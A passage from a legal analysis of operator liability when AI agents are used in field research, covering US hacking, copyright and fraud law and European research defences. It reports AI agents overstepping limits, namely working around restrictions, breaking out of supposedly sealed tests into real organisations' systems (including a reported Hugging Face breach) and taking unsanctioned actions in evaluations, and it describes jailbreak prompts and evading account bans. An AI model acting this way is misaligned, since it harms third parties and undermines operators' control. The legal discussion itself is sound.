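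For agents, this suggests that the operator's instructions matter a great deal. Suppose an operator tells an agent to get past an illicit market's login page, and the agent then wipes the market's database. The operator intended the entry and is in roughly Morris's position. If the operator told the agent to read public pages and it broke in, the operator intended no unlawful entry. Instructions such as "get the seller's payment address, whatever it takes" fall between these two cases. A prosecutor would say that whoever writes this has accepted any means in advance. Since Claude repeatedly worked around restrictions, operators would be wise to instruct the agent to stop when it meets a barrier.

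### Intent, recklessness and negligence

Recklessness lies between intent and negligence. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and goes ahead without a good reason, whereas a negligent person may not have noticed it. The CFAA's access offence requires intent. Once someone has intentionally entered a computer without authorization, the law also punishes damage they cause recklessly and, less severely, damage they cause without fault. Negligence matters mainly in civil suits under other laws.

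A mishap can count as recklessness if the operator knew of the risk beforehand. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's cyber evaluation, so an operator who now repeats that set-up is taking a known risk.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during tests that were supposed to be sealed off. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment. An operator who honestly believes that a test is sealed isn't disregarding a known risk, though they may have been careless in not checking.

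A California lawsuit may show how courts treat an operator's knowledge. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 29, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under the California hacking statute that Amazon tried to use. The statute covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone to access it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the complaint also cites a state law, in force since January, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

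The law about autonomous harm removes only one of an operator's defences. The plaintiff must still prove what the hacking statute requires, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. This is presumably why the complaint, as summarised in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control. Perplexity's defence would be of little use to OpenAI, which was running its own agents in its own test and not acting for a shopper.

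The Philadelphia tip is better seen as a question of negligence. The model was browsing random web pages, and so many pages have forms that its list of forbidden actions should arguably have covered them. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, more than ten weeks after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". But a negligence claim requires actual harm, and the police had already flagged the tip as spam and never passed it to their investigators. If detectives had spent a week on it, the gap in the instructions and the slow discovery would both have supported a claim against the company.

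Operators usually offer two assurances about such risks: a person approves what the agent does, and the system keeps a log. Approval helps most against an accusation of recklessness, because an operator who makes the agent wait for a person before it opens an account, submits a form or follows a link has plainly taken the danger seriously. It is also good evidence of reasonable care if the reviewer has time to read and understands each request. But approval can make intent easier to prove. If the agent asks to get around a login page and a research assistant clicks "yes", the assistant has supplied the intent that a prosecutor would otherwise have struggled to find.

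Logs are more useful for judging intent, because they can show that the operator asked for one thing and the agent did another. They can help either side on recklessness, since they might show that the operator shut the agent down within minutes of the first odd request, or that the agent was still running three days after a warning.

A log is a weak defense against a negligence claim if nobody reads it. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access, so an incident from January went unnoticed until August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, and it can at least argue that the task was very large. A team with a few hundred decoy conversations can read all of them, and a court would probably expect it to.

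The operator also has to hold the log. In its discussion of *Amazon v. Perplexity* as a problem of evidence, HaystackID warns that the record of what an agent did may be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own server can keep the whole record, but if the team rents a model, the developer may close its account and keep part of the record. Operators who want to delete their data to protect privacy, as Yao and colleagues did, could delete what the other people wrote and keep their own instructions, the approvals and a list of the agent's actions.

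## United States exemptions for good-faith security research

The Justice Department's May 2022 charging policy makes a federal hacking case against a careful security researcher unlikely, and copyright law has an exemption for researchers who break digital locks. Both use nearly the same definition of good-faith security research, because the department borrowed the Copyright Office's wording. A study that falls outside the definition can therefore lose both protections.

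### What federal prosecutors decline to charge

Under the policy in the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of the Department of Justice's manual, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing good-faith security research and intended to do so.

The researcher must work solely on a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of the class of devices or online services they tested, or of the people who use them. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner isn't acting in good faith.

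"Solely" is a strict word. A team that probes a payment system for flaws and also wants to see how customers react to a fake invoice has a second purpose. "Designed" is more forgiving because it concerns the plan, so an operator whose plan included sensible precautions does not necessarily lose protection when an agent does something unexpected. But operators now know that agents sometimes work around restrictions, and a plan that ignored this would be hard to describe as designed to avoid harm.

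Under the policy, prosecutors also will not bring a hacking charge merely because someone broke the terms of a website or online service open to the public. This part of the policy is more useful for field tests, and it isn't limited to research. The department's examples include using a pseudonym on a social network that prohibits them and "creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing, or rental websites", which is close to what the academics in *Sandvig* wanted to do.

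This protection ends once the platform expressly withdraws permission, for instance in a cease-and-desist letter that the defendant receives and understands. The requirement that the defendant understand the letter could help an operator whose agent filed it away unread. However, prosecutors can also prove awareness with other evidence, such as technology meant to keep the defendant out, even if it failed. An operator who keeps replacing banned accounts gives them evidence of this kind.

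Prosecutors must also consult the department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section before charging anyone under the statute. If the section recommends against a charge of exceeding authorized access, prosecutors need approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office to bring it. These requirements make a rash federal case less likely.

When a test falls outside these protections, prosecutors weigh several other factors, some of which could count against someone who operates an AI agent. One is whether the defendant used a "novel or sophisticated technique", which might well describe using an agent to run twenty false accounts.

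### What the policy leaves open

The policy was still in the manual in May 2026, marked as last updated in May 2022. The Department of Justice has moved the press release announcing it to an archive of material that may be outdated, but prosecutors work from the manual.

The chapter ends with a disclaimer that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court, so a defendant whose research fits the definition still can't use the policy to have a charge dismissed. EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022) points out that a future administration could rescind the policy at any time. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so an operator who runs a test while the policy is in force could still be prosecuted after it is withdrawn.

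The policy also covers only one federal statute, so it doesn't stop a federal prosecutor from charging wire fraud or a drug offence. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy doesn't affect private suits or state hacking laws, some of which EFF considers broader than the federal statute. Amazon's suit against Perplexity was private and relied partly on California law, so the policy would not have helped Perplexity.

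Another gap is research into harmful AI behaviour that isn't a security flaw. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties and sells AI testing, asked the department in April 2024 to extend the policy to such research. *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its submission to the White House's science office, reported that no extension had followed and asked that office to lead an effort across agencies. HackerOne would profit from wider protection, but its reading of the policy seems right, because the definition mentions only a "security flaw or vulnerability". HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The company has drafted a voluntary promise for other companies to adopt.

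### Section 1201 and digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, generally bans people from circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the statute defines circumvention as descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if people ordinarily have to supply information, such as a password, or apply a process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to access the work. Copyright covers software, so a researcher who decrypts a program to look for flaws can break this law even without pirating anything.

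Every three years the Copyright Office considers petitions for exemptions. Supporters must show that the ban hinders lawful uses of a class of works, or is likely to in the next three years. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, makes a recommendation, and the Librarian of Congress issues the final rule. An exemption lasts three years unless the Librarian renews it.

The security-research exemption covers computer programs. The researcher must work solely for good-faith security research, either on a lawfully acquired device or on a computer whose owner or operator has authorized the work. Unlike the charging policy, the exemption is a binding rule, so a researcher can rely on it if a copyright owner sues. It gives no defence under any other law, including the anti-hacking statute.

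### The 2024 request to cover AI research

In the 2024 round, a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the policy group OpenPolicy, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics that included Shayne Longpre supported the exemption and asked to widen it to "trustworthiness" research, which would cover discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs as well as bias. The opponents included an association of app developers and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The licensing bodies feared that the wording was broad enough to cover televisions and disc players with AI in them.

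The Justice Department's computer crime section backed the request. Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) quotes a letter in which the section recommended considering how to cover good-faith research into "bias and other harmful and unlawful outputs" of AI systems. The section acknowledged that the existing exemption "may not be sufficiently broad" for research outside security. This weakens the case for reading the charging policy broadly, since the policy took its definition from the same exemption. Senator Mark Warner also wrote in support of covering safety flaws.

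The U.S. Copyright Office accepted that the research was valuable and probably non-infringing, but it rejected the request for an exemption in October 2024. Supporters had to show that section 1201 was preventing the research. The Office concluded that the obstacle was instead the companies' control over their own hosted systems, because a company can close a researcher's account even with an exemption in place.

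The supporters' examples were weak evidence for an exemption. One research team had limited its experiments on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated attempts to defeat its safeguards led to account suspensions, but the team never said that copyright law had deterred it. In another case, Midjourney repeatedly banned a researcher who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, and there was no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him under section 1201. The office also worried that an unnecessary exemption could imply that everything outside it was illegal.

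The office went on to explain why it thought section 1201 probably did not cover the supporters' techniques:

- **New accounts.** A researcher who opens another account after a ban, or uses a valid account in breach of the terms, hasn't bypassed the login system. Most federal district courts that have considered the use of valid credentials agree.
- **Rate limits.** A researcher who waits between requests is complying with the limit. Switching internet addresses probably isn't circumvention either, though the office called its evidence on this "thin".
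- **Jailbreak prompts.** These are messages worded to get a model past its safeguards. The system appears to process them like any other message, so they don't disable a lock.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training can weaken a model's safeguards, but the safeguards are unlikely to count as an effective access control in the first place.

A researcher who broke into the login system, for example through a backdoor, could still violate section 1201. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the federal agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed about some jailbreaks and thought that using one to extract a model's hidden instructions would be circumvention.

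The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argues that researchers who receive threats over these techniques may now have grounds to call those threats bogus. Under the Copyright Office's reading, Yao and colleagues did not violate section 1201 when they reworded instructions that GPT-4 had refused. But a court could disagree, and the reading applies only to section 1201. Switching internet addresses after a warning letter, as Power Ventures did, can be legal under copyright law and still lead to liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

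Consent was also a problem for the request. The supporters' draft covered research on someone else's computer only with the permission of its owner or operator. The U.S. Copyright Office pointed out that researchers who had permission to test a hosted system would not need an exemption. NTIA proposed dropping the condition, but the Register had "significant reservations" about an exemption meant mainly for third-party servers that researchers had no legal right to use. She cited the risk of abuse and the cost to companies of running models for uninvited researchers. A field test without the platform's permission would need this kind of exemption, and opponents can now quote her objection.

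The Register suggested that Congress might wish to act on AI research. Legislation could go further than either existing protection because it could limit private suits and prosecutions under several federal laws at once.

### The 2027 round

The security-research exemption looks likely to be renewed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists it among the renewal requests, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which faces opposition. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

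It is unclear whether anyone has asked again for an AI research exemption. Petitions were due on August 24, 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office has sorted those for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, but its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) does not list the subjects of the classes. Supporters of any new exemption must submit their first evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. If AI researchers have petitioned, the 2024 decision suggests they will need a concrete example of research that someone abandoned because of section 1201.

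### Where the wording stops short of the three cases

The table shows how far each protection extends. Quotation marks show the words at which it stops.

| Case | Policy on security research | Policy on terms of service | Section 1201 exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | No: "security flaw or vulnerability" | Yes, until the platform "expressly revoke[s]" permission | Seldom needed; no for the conversation: "security" |
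| Purchase | No: "security flaw or vulnerability" | Only if the market is "available to the general public" | No, on the market's server: "authorization" |
| Platform | Doubtful: "security flaw or vulnerability" | Yes, until the platform "expressly revoke[s]" permission | Not needed to open accounts; no for breaking into the server: "authorization" |

The decoy case doesn't meet the definition, because the agent is investigating a person's lies and not a security flaw. An operator could argue that studying scams promotes the safety of WhatsApp users, which the last part of the definition mentions, but that isn't enough on its own. The policy on terms of service does protect the operator for using a false profile, but only from federal hacking charges.

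Copyright law could matter if the scammer sends the decoy an app, as happened in the CHATTERBOX pilot. If the team installs the app on its own phone and breaks the encryption to see what data the app steals, the exemption may apply, because the phone is lawfully acquired and looking for hidden spying is arguably security research. The copyright owner is presumably the scammer, who is unlikely to sue.

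The purchase case has the least protection. Buying pills doesn't test a computer for flaws, and no hacking policy covers drug offences. An agent that also broke into the market's website would probably fail the definition's last condition, because a researcher who copies the sellers' details for the police isn't trying to make drug markets more secure. The policy on terms of service might cover an agent that registers on an open market. It is less likely to apply if an administrator vets each new member, since the department's example of a public website allows registration "without human intervention". The department addressed criminal forums in separate guidance in 2020.

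The platform case depends on whether a gap in a marketplace's fraud checks counts as a security flaw. In 2024 NTIA proposed reading the term broadly enough to cover some harmful AI outputs, but the Copyright Office declined, and the Justice Department doubted in its letter that the existing exemption covered them. The operator must also design the test to avoid "any harm", which is difficult when real shoppers can see the listings. The operator has a fair argument for meeting this requirement if they remove each listing before anyone can pay, but not if they leave it up to count the victims.

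The policy on terms of service gives the operator a stronger defence, because the department's example of fictional accounts on rental websites closely matches what the agent does. Section 1201 shouldn't be a problem if the agent signs up in the ordinary way, but a CAPTCHA makes this less certain. Requiring visitors to supply an answer before they enter resembles the statutory definition of an access control, and the 2024 decision discussed accounts, rate limits and model safeguards but not CAPTCHAs.

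## Research defences in British and European hacking law

Portugal has gone further than the US Justice Department's charging policy by writing an exemption for security researchers into its criminal law. Prosecutors can't withdraw the exemption, and researchers can rely on it in court. Britain has promised a narrower defence but hasn't legislated yet. Both governments meant to protect people who look for security flaws, so either measure would do little for a team that uses AI agents to interact with scammers.

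### Portugal's Article 8-A

Portugal's Decree-Law 125/2025 appeared in the country's official journal on 4 December 2025 and took effect on 3 April 2026, according to *new legal framework for cibersecurity*, a guide by the law firm Garrigues. It mainly implements NIS 2, an EU cybersecurity directive that encourages member states not to prosecute security researchers but doesn't require them to create a defence. Portugal created one by adding Article 8-A to its cybercrime law.

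The English text of the Presidency of the Council of Ministers' *Draft Law No PL 298/XXIV/2024* (2025) sets out the conditions in full. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* and Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* describe similar conditions in the enacted article, though individual words may differ. (The draft calls the researcher "the agent", in the old legal sense of a person who acts. The term has nothing to do with AI.)

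The article covers the offences of unlawful access to a computer system and unlawful interception of data. A researcher avoids punishment only by meeting every condition.

The first condition is that the researcher must act with the "sole intention" of identifying vulnerabilities and must aim to improve security by disclosing them. Having a second purpose puts the researcher's protection at as much risk as under the American policy, but the Portuguese draft defines a vulnerability more broadly. It includes any weakness in a system or service that a cyber threat could exploit, and EU law defines a cyber threat to include events that could harm a system's users or other people. A gap in a marketplace's fraud checks fits that definition fairly well, but it is doubtful whether it counts as a "security flaw" in the United States.

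Neither the researcher nor anyone they rely on can have created the vulnerability. This could matter to an operator whose agent improvises. If the volunteer in AISI's evaluation had accepted the agent's malicious code and the agent had then exploited the resulting vulnerability, the operator could hardly have claimed that someone else created it.

The researcher also must not seek an economic advantage, or the promise of one, from the intrusion, apart from ordinary professional pay. A salaried academic or an employee of a security company can therefore qualify, but someone who breaks in and then asks the owner for a reward can't. Seeking a reward that the owner advertised beforehand is allowed because the article separately exempts anyone who acts with the owner's consent.

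The methods must be proportionate, which means that the researcher does only what is necessary to identify the flaw. They must avoid interrupting the service, deleting or damaging data, copying it without permission, or harming anyone. A breach of data protection law also disqualifies them. The draft then prohibits seven practices outright:

- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic
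- social engineering
- phishing
- stealing passwords or other sensitive information
- deliberately deleting or altering data
- deliberately damaging the system
- installing or distributing malicious software

The draft defines social engineering as "the act of deceiving managers or users of information systems" to obtain sensitive or confidential information. This describes decoys well, but the prohibition doesn't make them illegal, since chatting to someone isn't normally unlawful access and needs no exemption. The prohibition becomes a problem if the chat leads to a break-in. For example, if the agent persuades a scammer to reveal the login for a fake trading site and then uses it to look around, the operator would need the exemption for the entry but would have lost it through the deception.

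After finding a flaw, the researcher must immediately tell the system's owner or the person the owner has appointed to manage it, as well as the holder of any protected personal data obtained. The researcher must also tell the national cybersecurity authority without undue delay. These duties work well when the owner is, for example, a hospital, but reporting a flaw to a scammer alerts him to the investigation and helps him secure his site. The researcher could instead report to the scammer's hosting company and argue that it manages the system, but a court might not accept that argument.

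Portugal therefore doesn't require the owner's consent before the test. For research on other people's servers, this makes its rule much more useful than the American copyright exemption. But the rule is still written for cases where the researcher would want to help the owner.

The draft's last condition requires the researcher to keep the data they reported to the owner or the authority secret throughout, and to delete it within ten days of the fix. If the scammer never fixes the flaw, the ten days never start, though data protection law may require deletion anyway. An agent makes deletion harder because it may leave copies in screenshots, transcripts and an AI developer's logs.

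An operator could probably use an agent for an ordinary search for security flaws and still satisfy Article 8-A. The draft does not require a person to type each command, and the operator can block most of the prohibited methods in software and have the agent alert a person as soon as it finds something. But proportionality depends partly on what the agent did, so an operator with the right purpose could lose the exemption if the agent copied an entire customer database. The operator could then argue that they never intended the copying, but only as a defence to the original offence, not under Article 8-A.

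Researchers who comply fully still face some risk. The article removes punishment for unlawful access and interception, but not for other offences in the same law, such as computer forgery, and it doesn't stop the owner from suing. Inês Antas de Barros, a lawyer interviewed in VdA's *Cybersecurity law* (2025), supported the aim of stronger security but warned that applying the rule could carry risks.

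### Britain's missing defence

British researchers have no equivalent to Article 8-A. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to access a program or data, if they know the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A good motive may persuade prosecutors to drop a case or a judge to be lenient, but it doesn't make the access lawful.

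Under the Computer Misuse Act, access is unauthorized if the person lacks consent for access "of the kind in question" from someone entitled to give it. A marketplace could argue that it consents to people using its site but not to automated agents, and an operator who had read terms prohibiting bots would have trouble denying that they knew this. The Act doesn't settle whether breaking a site's terms is enough, so a British operator in the platform case can't count on an English judge agreeing with the American judge in *Sandvig*.

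Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act after a hacking incident involving the Duke of Edinburgh, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. The magazine also reports that police visited Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after someone wrongly connected his research with the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack. In 2020 a survey by the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform, found that 80% of security professionals worried about being prosecuted for doing their jobs. The campaign is not a neutral source, and its survey measured worry rather than prosecutions, but worry alone can lead people to abandon research.

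Ministers have been discussing reform since at least May 2021. In January 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected amendments that would have created a defence, arguing that criminals could exploit it. But on 3 December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at changing the law to create a "statutory defence" for researchers who spot and share vulnerabilities (CyberUp Campaign, *Latest News*).

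In February 2026, two MPs proposed adding reviews of the Computer Misuse Act to a cybersecurity bill. One of the reviews would have considered a defence for research. The MPs withdrew both proposals after ministers gave assurances about the government's plans, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*. In May, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, placed reform of the Act in a National Security Bill.

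### The limits in the British draft

A week later, people briefed on the plans described them to The Record, a news site run by the security company Recorded Future. The resulting article, *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, is the best public evidence of what the government intended, though it relies largely on unnamed sources and the Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

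The defence would cover only scanning internet-facing systems from outside for known weaknesses, which commercial services such as Shodan and Censys already do continuously from abroad. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, so they couldn't confirm that it was real or find out how serious it was. Industry professionals told The Record that this would make reports nearly worthless, because system owners usually want proof before they act.

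Only British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council could use the defence. About 300 people hold it, or roughly 0.4% of the industry's workforce. The requirement would exclude hobbyists, most academics and many people who report flaws for bounties. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government on cyber policy, said that tying protection to qualifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

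Those 300 would also have to carry out tests personally and couldn't direct others to do so. It is unclear what this means for agents. The officials' proposals, as described in May, didn't address AI systems.

On one possible reading, the agent is a tool. A researcher who starts a conventional scanner doesn't send each request by hand, but we would naturally say that the researcher did the scan. Section 1 supports this reading because it punishes a person for causing a computer to perform a function. If starting an agent is enough to make the operator guilty, it should also be enough to count as testing personally. It would be unfair for a court to treat the agent as a tool for the offence but as an assistant for the defence.

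But the rule against directing others suggests that the government wants the qualified person's own judgment at each step. An agent that picks its targets, reads the results and decides what to try next does much of what a junior colleague would do. On this reading, an operator who gave the agent a goal and left it to run unsupervised would have no defence. An operator who approved every request might have one, but would lose most of the speed that makes agents useful. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7, quoted by Computer Weekly, argues that defenders need automated scanning and AI-run attack exercises "at machine speed".

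The duty to stop is equally hard to apply to agents, because an agent might find a flaw and test it within the same second, before anyone reads the log. An operator could instruct the agent to halt at the first sign of a weakness, but agents sometimes work around restrictions, so a fixed control outside the model would be safer.

None of this would help with the three running examples, because posing as a victim, buying pills and posting fake listings are not scans. The plans would also leave it a crime to enter attackers' computers to study their campaigns. That ban obstructs research on scam sites more than any other part of British law.

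### The Home Office's reasons and the industry's reply

The Home Office told The Record that the bill would "balance supporting legitimate research with protecting national security". The department's main concern appears to be that a broad defence would give legal cover to malicious hackers. This concern has some merit, because a criminal caught halfway through an intrusion could say that he was about to report the flaw, and a jury might find that hard to disprove.

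Conditions can make a research defence harder for criminals to abuse, however. Portugal's exemption requires an immediate report to the owner, which few criminals could produce. Judging researchers by what they did also seems better than judging them by their qualifications, since accreditation doesn't guarantee honesty and would exclude careful students who lack it.

Industry representatives reply that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States are less restrictive and that none has reported difficulty in prosecuting cybercriminals. They also object to relying on official goodwill. A researcher whose company works with the police admitted to a senior officer having accessed a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer said not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Such an assurance doesn't bind prosecutors, and companies say they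 can't get insurance or instruct staff based on it.

Some people briefed on the plans suspected that the government mainly wanted to reduce its own legal risk. They said officials had acknowledged in meetings that the Act constrained the police and the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre responded that its activities comply with the law.

As of late November 2026, the government still expected to bring the National Security Bill forward "next year", according to *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026). Britain therefore has no research defence in force, and the proposed one does not protect tests that breach the Act today. The government's May proposals overlooked autonomous AI agents, but the October budget set aside £40 million for a unit to deal with threats from them.

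The planned reforms also include Cybercrime Risk Orders, which police expect in late 2027 or early 2028. These civil orders could restrict a suspect before there is enough evidence to prosecute, and breaching one could lead to prison (Poireault, 2026, *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*). Police want them for people such as a teenager who twice broke his bail conditions during the investigation into the 2024 attack on Transport for London. A university team is an unlikely target, but if Parliament passed both measures as described, police would gain a new power over hacking suspects and most researchers would gain no defence.

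### Belgium, the Netherlands, France and Germany

Campaigners often group these countries together as models for Britain, but their rules differ greatly.

Belgium has the strongest protection of the four, a statutory defence in force since February 2023 and now part of its 2024 cybersecurity law. A researcher must have no intention to defraud or harm, do only what is necessary and proportionate to verify a flaw, and send a first report to the organization and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of finding it. A full report must follow within 72 hours. The researcher can't publish the flaw without the centre's agreement. Unlike the British proposal, the defence lets researchers confirm that a flaw is real. A researcher using an AI agent could comply if someone is available to check the agent's findings and send the reports.

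The Netherlands relies on a published prosecution policy. Prosecutors consider whether the researcher served an important public interest, acted proportionately and had no less intrusive way to show the flaw. This test resembles the American charging policy but leaves more to judgment. A researcher whose agent tried thousands of passwords would probably fail it if one harmless request could have shown the flaw.

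French law protects researchers less than its reputation suggests. Under a 2016 law, the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, doesn't have to tell prosecutors about a person who reports a flaw in good faith and only to the agency. ANSSI also keeps the person's identity confidential. But the intrusion remains an offence, and the system's owner can still complain to the police.

Germany's justice ministry published a draft statutory defence in November 2024. It would have made access lawful if a researcher intended to find a security flaw and report it to someone who could fix it, and if the access was necessary for that. The governing coalition collapsed within days and the draft lapsed. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised legal certainty for security research, but such a promise doesn't protect a defendant in Germany or Britain. Operators in Germany remain subject to the existing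 hacking offences until a new law is in force.

These differences weaken the industry's claim about prosecutions. French, German and Dutch prosecutors have had little trouble partly because their countries kept the offence intact. Belgium and Portugal offer a better test of whether a statutory defence helps criminals, but Portugal's defence has been in force for only eight months.

### When a test crosses a border

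A criminal court applies its own country's law, including that country's defences. Portugal can decide not to punish an act under Portuguese law, but the same act can still be an offence under English law.

Under the Computer Misuse Act, an English court has jurisdiction if either the person or the computer was in England at the time. It could therefore try a researcher in Lisbon whose agent enters a server in Manchester, and complying with Article 8-A, including its reporting requirements, would be no defence. A researcher in Manchester who enters a server in Lisbon also commits the English offence by acting from England, even if Portuguese law would excuse the intrusion.

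Industry bodies told The Record that some British firms send sensitive research through countries with clearer laws. That may work if the staff and the target computers are all abroad, but not if someone in a London office directs the agent.

EU law requires every member state to punish serious cases of illegal access, but it contains no common research defence and doesn't require one state to honour another's. Extradition usually requires that the act be a crime in both countries, which would help a researcher who stays in Portugal. The European arrest warrant drops that requirement for computer crime if the maximum sentence in the country seeking the suspect is at least three years in prison, as it is in Germany for unlawful access to data. Portugal could still refuse to hand the researcher over if part of the act took place on its territory, but the researcher would risk arrest by travelling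 to Germany.

Agents make these problems more likely because they can cross borders without anyone noticing. One link in a scammer's message may lead to a site whose pages, login system and database are in three different countries. An operator can restrict an agent to approved addresses, but it is often hard to tell where a server behind a large cloud service is located. The cautious approach is to assume that the strictest country's law applies and let the agent access only what is open to the public.

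The table compares the rules for an agent that looks for security flaws. None of these rules provides a defence for deceiving a scammer or buying illegal goods.

| Country and status | Who is covered | Which acts | Main conditions | Could an agent comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, in force | Anyone | Unlawful access and interception | Sole aim of finding flaws; no gain; no prohibited methods; immediate report; deletion within ten days of the fix | Probably, with strict technical limits |
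| Britain, current law | Nobody | None | No research defence exists | No |
| Britain, plans described in May 2026 | About 300 accredited British nationals | Scanning internet-facing systems | Stop at the flaw; test personally | Unclear, because of "personally" |
| Belgium, in force | Anyone | Access needed to verify a flaw | No harmful intent; reports within 24 and 72 hours; no publication without agreement | Probably, if a person checks and reports in time |
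| Netherlands, prosecution policy | Anyone | Intrusions that prosecutors judge justified | Public interest; proportionate; no milder method | Possibly, but prosecutors decide afterwards |
| France, in force | People who report to ANSSI | None; ANSSI need not alert prosecutors | Good faith; report to ANSSI alone | The operator can report, but the agent's access remains an offence |
| Germany, lapsed 2024 draft | Anyone | Access needed to find a flaw | Intent to find and report it | Probably, but the draft has no legal force |

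## Fraud, impersonation and recording laws

The defences for security researchers excuse certain kinds of access to a computer, but not lying to a person. Most field tests depend on a lie, because even an agent that never breaks into anything uses a false name to get a conversation, an account or a payment address. Broadly, fraud law covers people who lie to get something of value.

### Research that fraud law can reach

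Xiao and colleagues studied this problem because they found little written about it. Courts and the Justice Department had narrowed American hacking law, and many researchers had concluded that they now risked only private lawsuits. But fraud is a crime as well as a civil wrong, so researchers could still be prosecuted.

Xiao and her co-authors define deception to include false or misleading statements by a system that a researcher controls, which covers what an AI agent tells people on the researcher's behalf. They found deception in every kind of method they surveyed, including penetration tests, web scraping, audits of algorithms and attacks on AI models. In one study, 102 automated accounts connected with more than 8,000 Facebook users who didn't know the accounts were fake. In another, researchers wrote tweets to attract cryptocurrency scammers and got them to reveal payment details.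 A team that posed as an advertiser on Facebook to look for discrimination limited the harm by advertising only real jobs. Xiao and her co-authors argue that the limits of fraud law are unclear, and they don't accuse any of these researchers of fraud.

Prosecutors have charged someone with fraud for deceiving only computers. The activist Aaron Swartz downloaded articles in bulk from the academic library JSTOR. The government charged him with wire fraud as well as hacking, partly because he had changed his computer's network addresses to look like other users. He died in 2013, before trial, so no court ruled on that theory. A researcher whose agent moves to a new internet connection after each ban could face the same accusation.

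### Wire fraud in the decoy case

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property through material lies (ones that would matter to the other side's decision), carried out over interstate communications with intent to defraud. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Some courts accept sending a message over the internet as interstate communication, so that requirement is unlikely to offer operators much protection.

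The property requirement is the decoy operator's strongest protection. The agent is used to get a payment address and a record of how the scam works, and information counts as property only in some circumstances. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), a journalist leaked a newspaper's investment column to traders before publication, and the Supreme Court held that the newspaper had a property right in its confidential business information. Xiao and colleagues warn that a researcher who learns a company's secrets by deception could face the same argument, even without making any money. But a scammer's payment address is hardly confidential, since he gives it to everyone he hopes will pay. The argument would apply better to his list of victims, though a prosecutor seems unlikely to bring a case to protect his rights in it.

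Hiding from a scammer that he is talking to software isn't enough for wire fraud, even though he would want to know. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a person doesn't take property merely by depriving someone of information that would help them make an economic decision.

A research team can argue that taking up a scammer's time is not fraud if the lost time is only a side effect of the study. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), New Jersey officials had closed traffic lanes to punish a mayor, which used up the paid time of public employees. The Supreme Court threw out their fraud convictions because the cost of that labour was an "incidental byproduct" of the scheme and not its aim. The argument is weaker for a hobbyist who sets out to waste the scammer's time.

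The materiality requirement gives the operator little protection. A lie is generally material if a reasonable person would consider it important, or if the speaker knows that the listener will. The widowed bookkeeper's false identity would probably meet this test, because a scammer who learned that she was a persona created for research would presumably stop writing.

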